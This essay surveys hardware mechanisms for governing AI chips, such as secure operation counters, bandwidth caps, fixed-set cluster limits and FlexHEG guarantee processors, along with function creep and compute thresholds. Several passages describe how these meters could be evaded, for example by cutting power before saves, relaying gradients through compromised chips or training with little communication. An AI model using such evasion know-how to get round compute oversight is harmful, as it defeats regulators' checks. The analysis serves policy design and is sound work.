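# Limiting what AI chip governance mechanisms can observe, and whether that keeps their scope narrow

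## Chip governance mechanisms and the worry that their reach will grow

AI chips are processors that perform very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Companies connect thousands of them in data centres to train AI models and later run them for customers. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using large amounts of data. Chip governance uses these chips as a point of control over AI. Most of it still consists of paperwork, such as export licences, sales records and figures that developers report about themselves. Newer proposals would move part of this work into the hardware through hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that report on its use or restrict it.

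A chip governance mechanism would operate close to some of the computer industry's most valuable secrets, and critics fear that a tool installed for one purpose will end up serving others. One response is to design the mechanism to record very little. An aggregate meter reports only totals or limits, such as the number of operations performed, the volume of data moved between chips or the number of chips joined together. It receives no information about the model, the data or the customer. Supporters hope this would prevent anyone from later using the meter to police what people compute or whom they serve. Whether limiting what a mechanism can observe keeps its scope narrow is an open question that depends on more than the device itself.

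### Why AI chips attract regulation

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, names three properties that make computing power easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. It is detectable, because large training runs need buildings full of equipment and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can stop a sale. It is quantifiable, usually in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic in AI computation. Concentrated supply also makes computing power easier to govern. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world made advanced chips (those below the 14-nanometre generation), and TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the most advanced production.

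Some laws already rely on these quantities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on large training runs and computing clusters, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that such rules rely on figures that developers supply, with no independent technical means of checking them. Export controls have a similar gap, since they assume that someone can tell where a chip is and who is using it after the sale but provide no way to find out.

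Hardware-enabled mechanisms are meant to fill these gaps, and interest in them has grown. *The Closing Window* (2026) urges governments to track AI chips while they can still restrain AI development, and proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to work. In November 2026, the Chip Security Act, a US bill requiring location checks on advanced chips, was one of three chip-security bills in contention for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A few weeks later Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

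### The parts of a hardware-enabled mechanism

Every chip governance mechanism needs a way to observe what the chip is doing. AI chips already contain performance counters, which tally operations, memory accesses and data movement so that engineers can find faults and speed up their programs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes "secure meters" that would count much the same things but would not be under the user's control. A user can reset an ordinary performance counter, which is harmless in debugging but would make the reading useless as evidence of compliance.

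A reading is of little use until some logic compares it with a rule, such as a limit on the number of operations used to train one model. This logic can run on the chip, on a second processor beside it or on a regulator's computer. The choice affects privacy because a regulator who does the comparison must receive the reading.

The device then reports the result using attestation. It signs a statement about its identity or state with a secret key, so the recipient can check that the statement came from a genuine device and that nobody altered it on the way. The report may contain a stream of measurements (telemetry) or a single yes or no.

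Some designs can also slow or stop the chip. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, distinguish verification from enforcement by the device. Under verification, the operator proves compliance and the authorities handle any punishment, whereas a device that enforces rules refuses to run a job that breaks them. A licence lock slows or stops a chip unless it holds a current signed authorisation, so whoever issues the licence decides whether the chip can run normally.

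The last part is a way to update the mechanism. Engineers need it to repair security flaws, but it can also deliver new rules. The update authority consists of the parties whose signatures can authorize changes to a deployed mechanism's code or rules.

Many of these mechanisms are still only proposals. Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by function and readiness, and places tamper-resistant counting of operations on the chip among those that still need research and development. Ansari cites one estimate that this work would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

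FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, combines all of these parts in one design. Petrie and colleagues developed it from a concept by co-author David Dalrymple. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer placed between the chip and the outside world. This processor could read everything going into or out of the chip, and part of the chip's internal state. It would check the chip's work against rules and sign "receipts" for it. If three chips had worked on a model, their processors could add up the operations recorded on their receipts and disclose only that the total stayed below a set limit. An attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the secret keys and, in some versions, destroy the chip. The design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it, and signed updates could change the rules. Unlike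 an aggregate meter, which receives little information in the first place, a FlexHEG device would handle nearly everything and disclose little of it.

### Creeping change and open decisions

Scope expansion, usually called function creep, is the use of a mechanism for purposes beyond the one that justified its introduction. The law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" but none had analysed it. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in the proper activity of a data-processing system, where the change is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

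The definition concerns a change in what the system is properly for. The change is transformative, so a mere increase in volume does not count. It is also imperceptible, because each step looks like more of the same even though together they amount to a change of kind. This makes it contestable, since the public never had the debate that such a change called for. Suppose an agency installs operation counters to check what developers report about their largest training runs. It lowers the reporting threshold a few times. Then it begins to match the readings with lists of customers, at first only to decide whom to audit. No single step looks like a new policy, but by the end the agency is using the counters to help supervise customers.

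An openly decided change of purpose is different, because opponents know what to oppose when a legislature debates a new use, votes on it and publishes the result. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chip Security Act would require location verification within 180 days and then an official assessment of further features, such as throttling a chip's performance. The government could make those features mandatory within two years, which could considerably extend the reach of the rules. But this second stage is written into the bill, so it fits Koops's definition poorly.

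Some writers think the word "creep" makes the phenomenon sound too unusual. An essay published by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, disagrees with Koops on this point. It argues that the capacity to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect repurposing as normal. The opinion article *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* applies the worry to chips, arguing that hardware controls would be a problem even if they were safe for data security and privacy. Supporters such as Petrie and colleagues also accept that a global regime for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse".

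For a company that does not want the state to vet its clients, it makes little difference whether the state gained that power through gradual expansion or a new law. Limits on observation would have to hold up against both. They may work better against gradual expansion because it tends to use existing data, whereas a legislature can order new data to be collected.

### Protection by architecture and protection by policy

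Information minimisation means designing a system to collect and release only what its stated purpose needs. It draws on older privacy principles, which the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario lists as purpose specification (stating what the data are for), collection limitation (gathering only what that purpose needs) and use limitation (using the data only for that purpose).

*Engineering Privacy* (Spiekermann and Cranor, 2009) distinguishes two ways to put such principles into practice. Privacy-by-policy relies on notice and choice, meaning that an organisation tells people what it does with their data and lets them decide. Privacy-by-architecture reduces the collection of identifiable data, and favours anonymisation and storing and processing data on the user's own equipment.

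For chips, policy protection might mean that the chip keeps a detailed log of every job, but a statute forbids the regulator to read anything except the total. With architectural protection, the chip has a counter and keeps no log. Both arrangements normally give the regulator the same number. If somebody in authority wants more, a court order, an amendment to the statute or a disobedient official is enough to open the log under policy protection. Under architectural protection, somebody has to change the equipment or its code, and there is still no detailed record of jobs that ran before the change.

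The fit is imperfect, partly because Spiekermann and Cranor wrote about personal data, while the secrets in an AI data centre are largely commercial, such as weights, training data and client lists. Anonymisation is also less useful here, because a regulator will often know who owns a large data centre before looking at any meter. FlexHEG falls between the two approaches. Processing stays on the owner's premises, as privacy-by-architecture recommends, but a component inside the enclosure can access the information that outsiders are not supposed to get.

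### Rules about content and rules about customers

Critics worry most about two kinds of later demand. One is a content rule, which limits the models, data or outputs that the authorities allow. An example is a ban on training with data relevant to the development of biological weapons. An essay from the think tank IFP describes proving compliance with such a ban as one of the more ambitious uses of hardware-enabled verification. Checking compliance requires information about the data. Petrie and colleagues suggest that receipts could include hashes, short fingerprints computed from a file, which a developer could later use to show an auditor exactly which data went into a model. To show that a forbidden kind of data was not used, they offer what they call a naive solution, proving that all the data came from known, audited datasets. An operation counter can do none of this, because it adds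 one for each multiplication whether the numbers represent protein sequences or film reviews.

A customer rule concerns who may use the computing power, for example a ban on serving firms from a named country. Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* already calls for overseers to know whether "prohibited entities" are using exported chips, and in the same passage calls for metering that reveals no sensitive data. But the facts needed to apply such a rule are seldom inside the machine. The identity checks that Ansari describes cover a customer's beneficial owners, key personnel and stated purpose, all of which come from documents. Petrie and colleagues concede that even a FlexHEG device, with all its access, could not establish who really benefits from a job. It also could not determine intentions, because a search for flaws in a computer system looks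 the same on the chip whether the customer means to repair them or to exploit them.

A content rule creates pressure for a device that observes more, whereas a customer rule mostly puts pressure on the people who keep the accounts.

### The hope and two doubts

The strongest argument for minimal observation is that nobody can get information from a device that never received it. This protection doesn't depend on officials, or their successors, keeping a promise not to look. It works equally well against a court order, a stolen password and a bribed employee, and outsiders can confirm it by examining the design. Companies and rival governments that would never accept an inspector among their servers might accept a counter on those terms. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group, makes a version of this argument for location-checking software, which it says could not reveal what models a chip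 trains, what data it processes or what computations it runs.

This argument shows that the device will keep some information secret. This secrecy will keep the rules narrow only if the authorities have no other source for what they want and the device does not change.

The first assumption is doubtful because a demand may be met by other means. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) observe that a government could fairly easily restrict purchases of powerful chips to licensed cloud providers, then require those providers to monitor and control what their customers do. They offer this as reassurance that FlexHEG would add nothing qualitatively new to the power of a determined state. It is much less reassuring to anyone who hoped that limiting what a meter observes would restrain that power. Cloud providers already keep billing records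 and know how many chips each client rents, and a licence lock could make a chip's operation depend on facts that officials learned elsewhere.

The second assumption may fail because people can change the device, and "never receives" describes only its current design. IFP's essay favors deployed hardware that can adapt to unforeseen uses and accept updates when policy requirements change. In a FlexHEG device, new firmware (the built-in software that runs the guarantee processor) could apply a new rule to data that already pass through the device. A plain counter with no connection to the data is harder to convert because an update cannot add a wire, though the counter in the next generation of chips could have one.

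## Counting operations, bandwidth and cluster size without reading the work

Meters for operations, bandwidth and cluster size all report little, but the privacy of each depends on both what its sensor can read inside the machine and what the device sends out. A design can tightly restrict one but not the other.

### Operation counters

Each arithmetic instruction on an AI chip performs a known number of operations. An operation counter adds that number to a running total whenever the chip completes one. The counter needs only a signal that the instruction has finished.

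The performance counters in today's chips already do much of this. On Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, they measure floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links, according to Ansari. A secure meter must prevent the user from resetting them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests allowing resets only on set occasions, such as when a licence is renewed, and keeping important totals in a monotonic counter, whose stored value can rise but never fall, even when the chip loses power.

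Storing the total is difficult because flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, is slow to write to and wears out, so a chip cannot save every operation there. The paper suggests saving the total about once an hour and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge for a last save when the power fails. Without the capacitor, an operator could cut the power just before each save and erase up to an hour of operations from the total. For a chip performing 400 trillion operations per second, that is about 1.4 × 10^18 operations each time. At the same speed, an ordinary 64-bit counter would fill up in about 13 hours, so the meter would need a wider counter or larger units.

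The chip signs the total before reporting it. The paper proposes a registry of the public keys for checking these signatures, so that officials can match each key to an ownership record. The report contains the total and the chip's identity, but nothing that directly reveals the program, the model, the data or the client who ordered the job. It can be traced to the chip's owner because a regulator could not tell from anonymous totals whether every chip had reported.

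### Bandwidth meters and caps

When many chips train one model, they constantly exchange intermediate results over the interconnect, the links between them. A bandwidth meter counts the bytes that pass through a port. It stores and can report a total or a peak rate without keeping the data.

A network tap could sit on the same cable as a byte counter, but it would handle the data itself and not just measure its volume. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes taps that would intercept the data moving between chips and compare it with the work the operator declared. That data can include gradients, the corrections that training makes to a model's weights, so a tap handles some of what the developer wants to keep secret.

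A bandwidth cap needs even less information. It limits the port to a set speed, and the device doesn't have to store or send anything. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* also describes combining a cap with a secure meter. Regulators would read the meter to check that a cluster stays within the bandwidth allowed for a particular user, then adjust that user's cap. The meter wouldn't record the user's name, so someone would have to use other records to match its readings to the user.

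In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could transfer 600 gigabytes per second or more, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia responded with the A800, whose chip-to-chip link ran at 400 gigabytes per second, down from 600 on the A100 it replaced in China, as AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reported. This cap on transfer speed revealed nothing about anyone's work, but officials concluded that chips below it could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. In October 2023 they removed interconnect speed from the criteria, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

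### The fixed set and other limits on cluster size

Another approach is to limit which chips can connect at high speed. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed a "fixed set", in which chips in a pod can exchange data at full speed with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Ansari describes a related proposal, which came out of a US government request for comment, to keep communication outside the pod below 1 gigabyte per second, compared with about 900 on the H100's fastest links. Customers could still run models or train smaller ones inside a pod, but they would struggle to combine many pods for one very large training run.

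Each chip in the pod stores the identities of its permitted partners. Another chip must prove its identity cryptographically before the two can exchange data at high speed. The sensor reads the partner's identity and the limit works locally, so no report has to leave the building. A regulator might still want a signed statement that the pod is intact, but that statement would not disclose how much work the pod had done.

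An alternative is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with, which a regulator or another trusted authority could raise or lower. This does not reliably limit the size of the whole cluster, because a device usually has information only about its immediate neighbours. If each chip may connect to at most eight others, a thousand chips could still form a chain in which none has more than two neighbours. Limiting the whole cluster requires a map of it, or a closed list that every member shares, as in the fixed set.

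That map can stay inside the data centre or go to an outsider. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a procedure in which the operator first declares which chips will communicate. The guarantee processors then need their partners' public keys to set up encrypted links. Two versions of this step connect the chips in the same way. In one, the processors look up the keys in a local table, which keeps the cluster's layout private. In the other, they request permission from an external governance system, which reveals the layout to that system before the job begins.

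Repairs also complicate the fixed set, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and their replacements will not be on the original list. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* identifies how to update the set securely as an open research question. Any solution would give somebody the power to decide which chips may join.

### How much each data source exposes

The three meters use only some of the information available in a data centre. Petrie and Aarne list five sources that a FlexHEG device could use and explain how each could help check rules. The table below ranks those sources by how much of the work they would expose.

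| Data source | What a sensor there could read | What this exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Weights, data and intermediate results on the chip | Nearly all of the work, including complete snapshots |
| Network traffic | Results that chips send one another | Parts of the model and the way the job is divided |
| Instructions | Programs sent to the chip | The kind and size of the calculations, without the numbers in them |
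| Performance counters | Totals for operations, memory accesses and link use | The amount and mix of activity |
| Power | Electricity use over time | The level and rhythm of activity |

The relative ranking of network traffic and instructions is debatable. Traffic can contain pieces of the model, but a developer with an unusual training method might care more about the instructions. The ranking also assumes that the sensor reads the traffic's contents. If it only counts bytes, network traffic belongs with the performance counters. Measurement frequency matters too, since frequent power readings expose more than a monthly electricity bill. An existing FlexHEG prototype uses high-resolution power measurements, and Petrie and Aarne note that power signatures could help identify types of workload.

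The data sources that expose the most also tend to support the most ambitious rules. Memory access could let a device check claims about a model's architecture, which it could not do from an operation total. Security also creates pressure to collect more. Petrie and Aarne recommend several independent sources because a cheat would then have to falsify all of them. A regulator might reasonably want power readings to check an operation counter, but each extra sensor adds to what the system can observe.

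### Limits on the sensor and limits on the output

FlexHEG's guarantee processor reads nearly everything, but it could release only a signed certificate that the work met a rule. This can look more private to a regulator than a counter, because the certificate only confirms compliance while the counter reports a number.

The chip's owner faces a different risk, because the guarantee processor can read the weights and a flaw in its code or a hidden backdoor might release them. The same flaw in a simple counter could release only the count, as long as the counter is connected to nothing else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* argues more generally that giving a monitor access to more of the chip increases both the risk of leaks and the opportunities for attack. The paper leaves open how much access a secure processor needs to tell different kinds of work apart. Performance counters might be enough,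 or the processor might have to inspect the memory that holds the customer's application.

Two devices can produce the same operation totals but differ in how much of the chip they can read. One might be a circuit connected only to the arithmetic units, while the other is firmware on a processor that can read the whole chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia AI chip contains 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which belong to a management system with access to everything on the chip. They consider such processors promising places to run checks. Network cards, another candidate, can also read an AI chip's memory directly. Reusing existing parts would save years of hardware development, but then only the meter's current code would limit what it reads.

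Outsiders can also confirm that a sensor is narrow by examining its wiring, but to trust that an output is narrow, they need confidence in the software and in everyone who can replace it. Petrie and Aarne suggest comparing the open-source design with scans of randomly chosen chips, and running the same checks on processors from several manufacturers. These steps would help expose a secret backdoor, but they would not stop an authorised party from openly changing what the processor releases.

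Even a device that releases very little may have to send more than its one-word answer. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks across a chip, each of which needs authorisation to keep working. The blocks must first send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers, so that nobody can reuse an old authorisation. The paper acknowledges that this may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. Random numbers look much like encrypted data, so an operator cannot easily tell whether a message hides something. A message of that size could easily hold the key that protects a large model's weights, though not the weights themselves.

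### A training run of 10^26 operations

The US executive order of 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Suppose a company trains a model of that size on chips rated at about 989 trillion operations per second, which is the H100's speed for a common type of 16-bit arithmetic. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40% of this speed on average:

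- Operations per chip per day: 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.42 × 10^19
- Chip-days needed: 10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million
- Chips needed to finish in 100 days: about 29,300

Each chip's operation counter would rise by about 3.4 × 10^19 a day and, if it started from zero, reach 3.4 × 10^21 by the end of the run. That total is roughly 1/29,300 of the reporting threshold, so a regulator would have to add up readings from many chips to detect the run.

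A bandwidth meter on a 900-gigabyte-per-second link would record at most about 78 petabytes a day. The actual figure would depend on how the company divided the model among its chips. A complete map of the cluster would show about 29,300 connected devices. Under a fixed set with pods of 256 chips, for example, the company would need 115 pods and would have to coordinate them over the slow outside connections. The fixed set would not record the training run, because it only restricts connections.

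Suppose the data centre rents the same chips first to a drug company training on protein sequences, then to a military contractor training on satellite images. If both run the same program on the same quantity of data, with models of the same size, the operation totals, bytes exchanged and number of connected chips will match. In practice, two customers would rarely run identical jobs, and differences between their readings might offer clues, but the record has no field for the customer.

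### Running totals, periodic totals and yes-or-no answers

The same operation counter can support several kinds of report, including a running total of operations since the chip entered service. This total is simple and hard to manipulate, because any fall in it would reveal tampering. However, it discloses more each time someone reads it. A regulator who collects it every day can subtract yesterday's figure from today's to get a daily record of activity.

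A periodic total covers a fixed interval, such as three months. In the example, a chip that worked for all 90 days of a quarter would report about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, and the regulator could not tell how the work varied from day to day. Shorter intervals protect less, since hourly totals would show when the company started, paused and finished the run.

The chip could also compare the total with a limit and sign only a yes or no. If the limit were 10^21 operations per quarter, each chip in the example would exceed it after about 29 days, but the report would not show by how much. This protection fails if the regulator can choose a new limit and ask again about the same period. Each answer could halve the range of possible totals, so 20 questions would narrow the range to about a millionth of its original size. A yes-or-no meter therefore needs a fixed limit, or at least a restriction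 on repeated questions.

Reporting less information also makes errors harder to catch. An auditor who sees a chip's total operations might notice that the number is too low for the electricity the chip used. If the chip reports only a "no", the auditor can't tell whether the answer is true or came from a broken meter. For ordinary domestic reporting, a quarterly total may be a better compromise than a single bit, since it hides daily activity but still lets the auditor check for errors.

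### How ready the meters are in 2026

No design for secure operation counting is ready for large-scale use. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still lists verifiable reporting of AI activity and taps on the links between chips among recent proposals. Ansari's April 2026 review compares three ways to build an operation meter. Adapting the existing performance counters would cost least but offer the weakest protection against someone determined to cheat. Spreading small security blocks across the chip would provide redundancy, and 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. A FlexHEG-style guarantee processor would be easier to protect physically but would create a single point of failure.

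Ansari suggests adapted counters for domestic rules, where cloud providers are likely to cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements. The design recommended for the parties that trust each other least is therefore also the one whose sensor can read the most, which is awkward for information minimisation.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with FlexHEG built in would take about four to eight years to displace older ones in leading AI development, similar to the estimate Ansari cites for on-chip counting. Devices attached to existing chips could arrive sooner, but Baker and colleagues expect cheaters to be able to get around both built-in and attached devices until research makes substantial progress.

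Assessments of bandwidth and cluster limits vary more because these limits can involve very different equipment. A fixed speed cap is proven technology, as the A800 showed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites an estimate that fixed-set mechanisms need less than a year of research. The quickest options it describes rely on slower cables or physical separation between pods, so they require inspections to check that nobody has changed the wiring. Ansari also rates external limits as feasible in the near term but calls restrictions built into the chips speculative.

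It is less certain that these limits would still stop a large training run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that a few compromised chips could pass averaged gradients between pods that are supposed to be separate. Developers are also learning to train with much less communication. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work by Google DeepMind that cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with similar model performance. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by current standards, but nobody has published an analysis showing which bandwidth limit would block the largest training runs without restricting other scientific computing.

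## Why compute totals create demand for finer data

A regulator may come to want more than compute totals even if its purpose stays the same. European and American rules set thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations for training a single model, but an operation counter records the work of a single chip. Applying the thresholds to counter readings therefore requires knowing which chips worked on the model and whether the model draws on results from elsewhere.

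Developers can declare these facts, but a false declaration may be hard to spot. As Petrie and Aarne point out, a company might report that most of its data centre's computation serves customers when all of it goes into one training run. The counters would show the same total in both cases.

### Adding up the work behind one model

Petrie and Aarne sketch a scheme in which FlexHEG devices would add up compute themselves. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip, much like the single-chip meters described earlier. It also logs the other chips whose work could have influenced the data it now holds.

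The operator first switches every chip off and on to clear its memory. The guarantee processor then creates a session identifier, a label for that period of work, and sets the session's operation count to zero. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the guarantee processor puts its whole log in front of the data. The receiving processor adds any new sessions to its own log. For a session already there, it keeps the higher count, which is the more recent because counts can only rise. The counts in the log add up to the number of operations that could have contributed to the result.

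The log needs a separate entry for each chip because a single tally would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back.

| Event | With a single tally | With one entry per chip |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A's tally: 2,000 | A's log: A 2,000 |
| B receives A's result and performs 1,000 | B's tally: 3,000 | B's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 |
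| A receives B's result | A's tally: 5,000 | A's log: A 2,000, B 1,000 (total 3,000) |

If each chip kept a single tally, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000. If A then sent the result back to B, B's tally would rise to 8,000, though neither chip had done more work. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so a single tally would soon be useless.

Each chip's entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count. A log covering a million sources would take roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips typically send one another. For the cluster of 29,300 chips in the earlier example, the log would be under one megabyte.

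The log records which sessions contributed to which result, though it holds no weights, training data or customer names. Anyone who wants to combine results later needs that detail. A developer might merge two sets of results, each with a certificate for 6 × 10^25 operations. If the same chips did the early work for both, the true total could be well below 1.2 × 10^26, but no one could detect the overlap from the two totals alone. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that certificates for exported data include the detailed log. Another guarantee processor could make the comparison and keep the log from the regulator, but some device would still have to read a partial history of the work to produce an accurate total.

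### Data from outside the cluster

Training data and users' messages enter the cluster from outside without a log. Some of this material may have taken heavy computation to produce. For instance, a collection of worked mathematics problems could come from a textbook or from another AI model. If the scheme ignored outside data, its total would omit any computation used to produce that data. Petrie and Aarne suggest either auditing such data or delaying it.

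Under an audit, the guarantee processor hashes the incoming data and logs the hash with the amount of data. An auditor inspects the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and signs a statement that people produced it. Anyone can then check that the auditor's hash matches the one in the log.

This brings data inspection back into a design meant to count operations. The log still holds only a hash, but an auditor has now read some of the training data. The auditor only has to establish where the data came from, yet the same arrangement could support a rule about its content. The audited-dataset proof described earlier, meant to show that a model used no forbidden data, needs the same kind of hashes and auditor, so switching to that use would mostly mean giving the auditors new instructions.

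A delay can be enforced without anyone reading the data, because an auditor or a public blockchain only has to show that the data's hash existed some time earlier. In Petrie and Aarne's example, the devices halt any workload at 10^26 operations and outside data must be three months old. Reaching 10^27 operations through successive workloads would then take at least 30 months. A delay of a few seconds might hinder simultaneous jobs from working together, since chips that share a job need to exchange data rapidly.

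The delay suits information minimisation much better but is less practical. A library of old books can wait three months, but a chatbot has to answer customers' questions promptly. The scheme would therefore admit small amounts of unexplained data and log how much had accumulated. Developers who need a lot of fresh data might well prefer an audit to a three-month wait, in which case the regulated companies themselves would ask for inspection.

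### Whether totals are enough to verify an agreement

A more basic objection to totals applies to agreements between states that do not trust each other. If a state has made promises about what data a model is trained on or what the model is used for, other states can learn little from even a perfectly accurate total about whether it has kept them. People who raise this objection want evidence about individual workloads.

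One way to collect finer data would be to put taps on a data centre's network links. The taps would send the verifier only hashes of the traffic, while the operator kept the traffic itself. The verifier would then pick some of the hashes at random, and the operator would have to feed the matching data into a secure on-site computer, which would check it and release a short answer. Sampling keeps the burden low. If 3,000 randomly chosen workloads all pass an accurate check, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of all workloads would fail it, however large the data centre is.

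Such a system would disclose little to the verifier, but it is not designed to keep the scope narrow. Its supporters want programmable checking software and evidence detailed enough for many possible rules, so that verifiers can apply new tests to old records. Verifiers could not do this with an operation counter, which keeps no such records.

*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues that finer checks need not expose users. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that can attest to the code it runs. It could force every request to an AI model through access controls, safety filters and audit logs without anyone reading the conversations. Gloria Z sees the difficulty of auditing the hardware as the biggest obstacle. Even if engineers overcame it and users kept their privacy, the scope of the controls could still grow,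 because access controls can enforce rules about customers and safety filters can enforce rules about content.

Defenders of coarse meters can reply that a total only has to indicate where to look. A regulator who sees an unexpectedly high reading can demand documents, interview staff or send inspectors. Harack, Trager and colleagues give this reply some support in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They regard every verification tool as imperfect and recommend combining tools to make up for the weaknesses of each. Satellite images and intelligence work, for example, can give a rough picture of another state's investment in chips and power.

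The reply is convincing within one country, where a regulator can compel a company to answer. Investigators would still see detailed data, but only after something had prompted them to look, so nobody would have to keep a standing record of everyone's work. The reply is weaker between rival states, because a suspected state may refuse to let anyone in. Harack and colleagues also find that outside observation is of limited use for checking rules about computations. They judge that states could not verify such rules for data centres today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would need special verification hardware in data centres and a separate facility, checked by both sides, for running confidential tests.

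A coarse trigger also has to go off. If developers can train a dangerous model without crossing the threshold, no investigation begins.

### Training compute as a guide to capability

Thresholds rest on the idea that models trained with more computation are more capable. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were relying on the narrower idea that progress comes from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to reasoning models, which use more computation to work out each answer. A training total leaves out that computation because it takes place when people use the model.

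The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score, shows the effect. According to Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles it, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but GPT-4o scored 127 on the index and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. An operation counter would include that stage in its total, but it would count every operation equally, even though an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than one spent on pretraining.

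Better methods also let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 operations, and often far less, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. The 10^26 threshold in the US order of 2023 would have missed them if the order had still been in force.

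A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold. With the chips and speeds assumed in the earlier example, a training run needs about 2,930 chips to reach 10^25 operations in 100 days, and about 293 to reach 10^24. Each step down would bring in more companies and universities whose models pose no special risk. The regulator would then need other information to tell the risky projects from the rest.

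Compute totals are harder to assemble when training is spread over distant sites. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train this way with little loss of efficiency, so verification has to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The FlexHEG log could still provide the total because it travels with the data. With ordinary counters, an official would have to find out which sites were working together, probably from network or customer records.

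Compute is still worth measuring. Harack and colleagues expect control of chips to stay relevant however AI methods change, because AI has to run on hardware and specialised chips far outperform other kinds. A rule that limits how much computing power a company or country may use needs only a total. Demand for finer data arises when the total is used as a proxy for something else, such as how dangerous a model is.

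### A limit based on perplexity

A proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist would replace the stand-in with a measurement of the model. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a test text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens:

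- Loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all the tokens
- Perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

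Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders made a broader case for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people.

A meter that records only totals could not check a perplexity limit. Counts of operations, bytes and chips do not measure the probabilities a model assigns, and two training runs of the same size can produce models with different perplexities. Checking the limit requires running the model on the test text. A sealed processor could do that and release a single number, but it would need access to the model.

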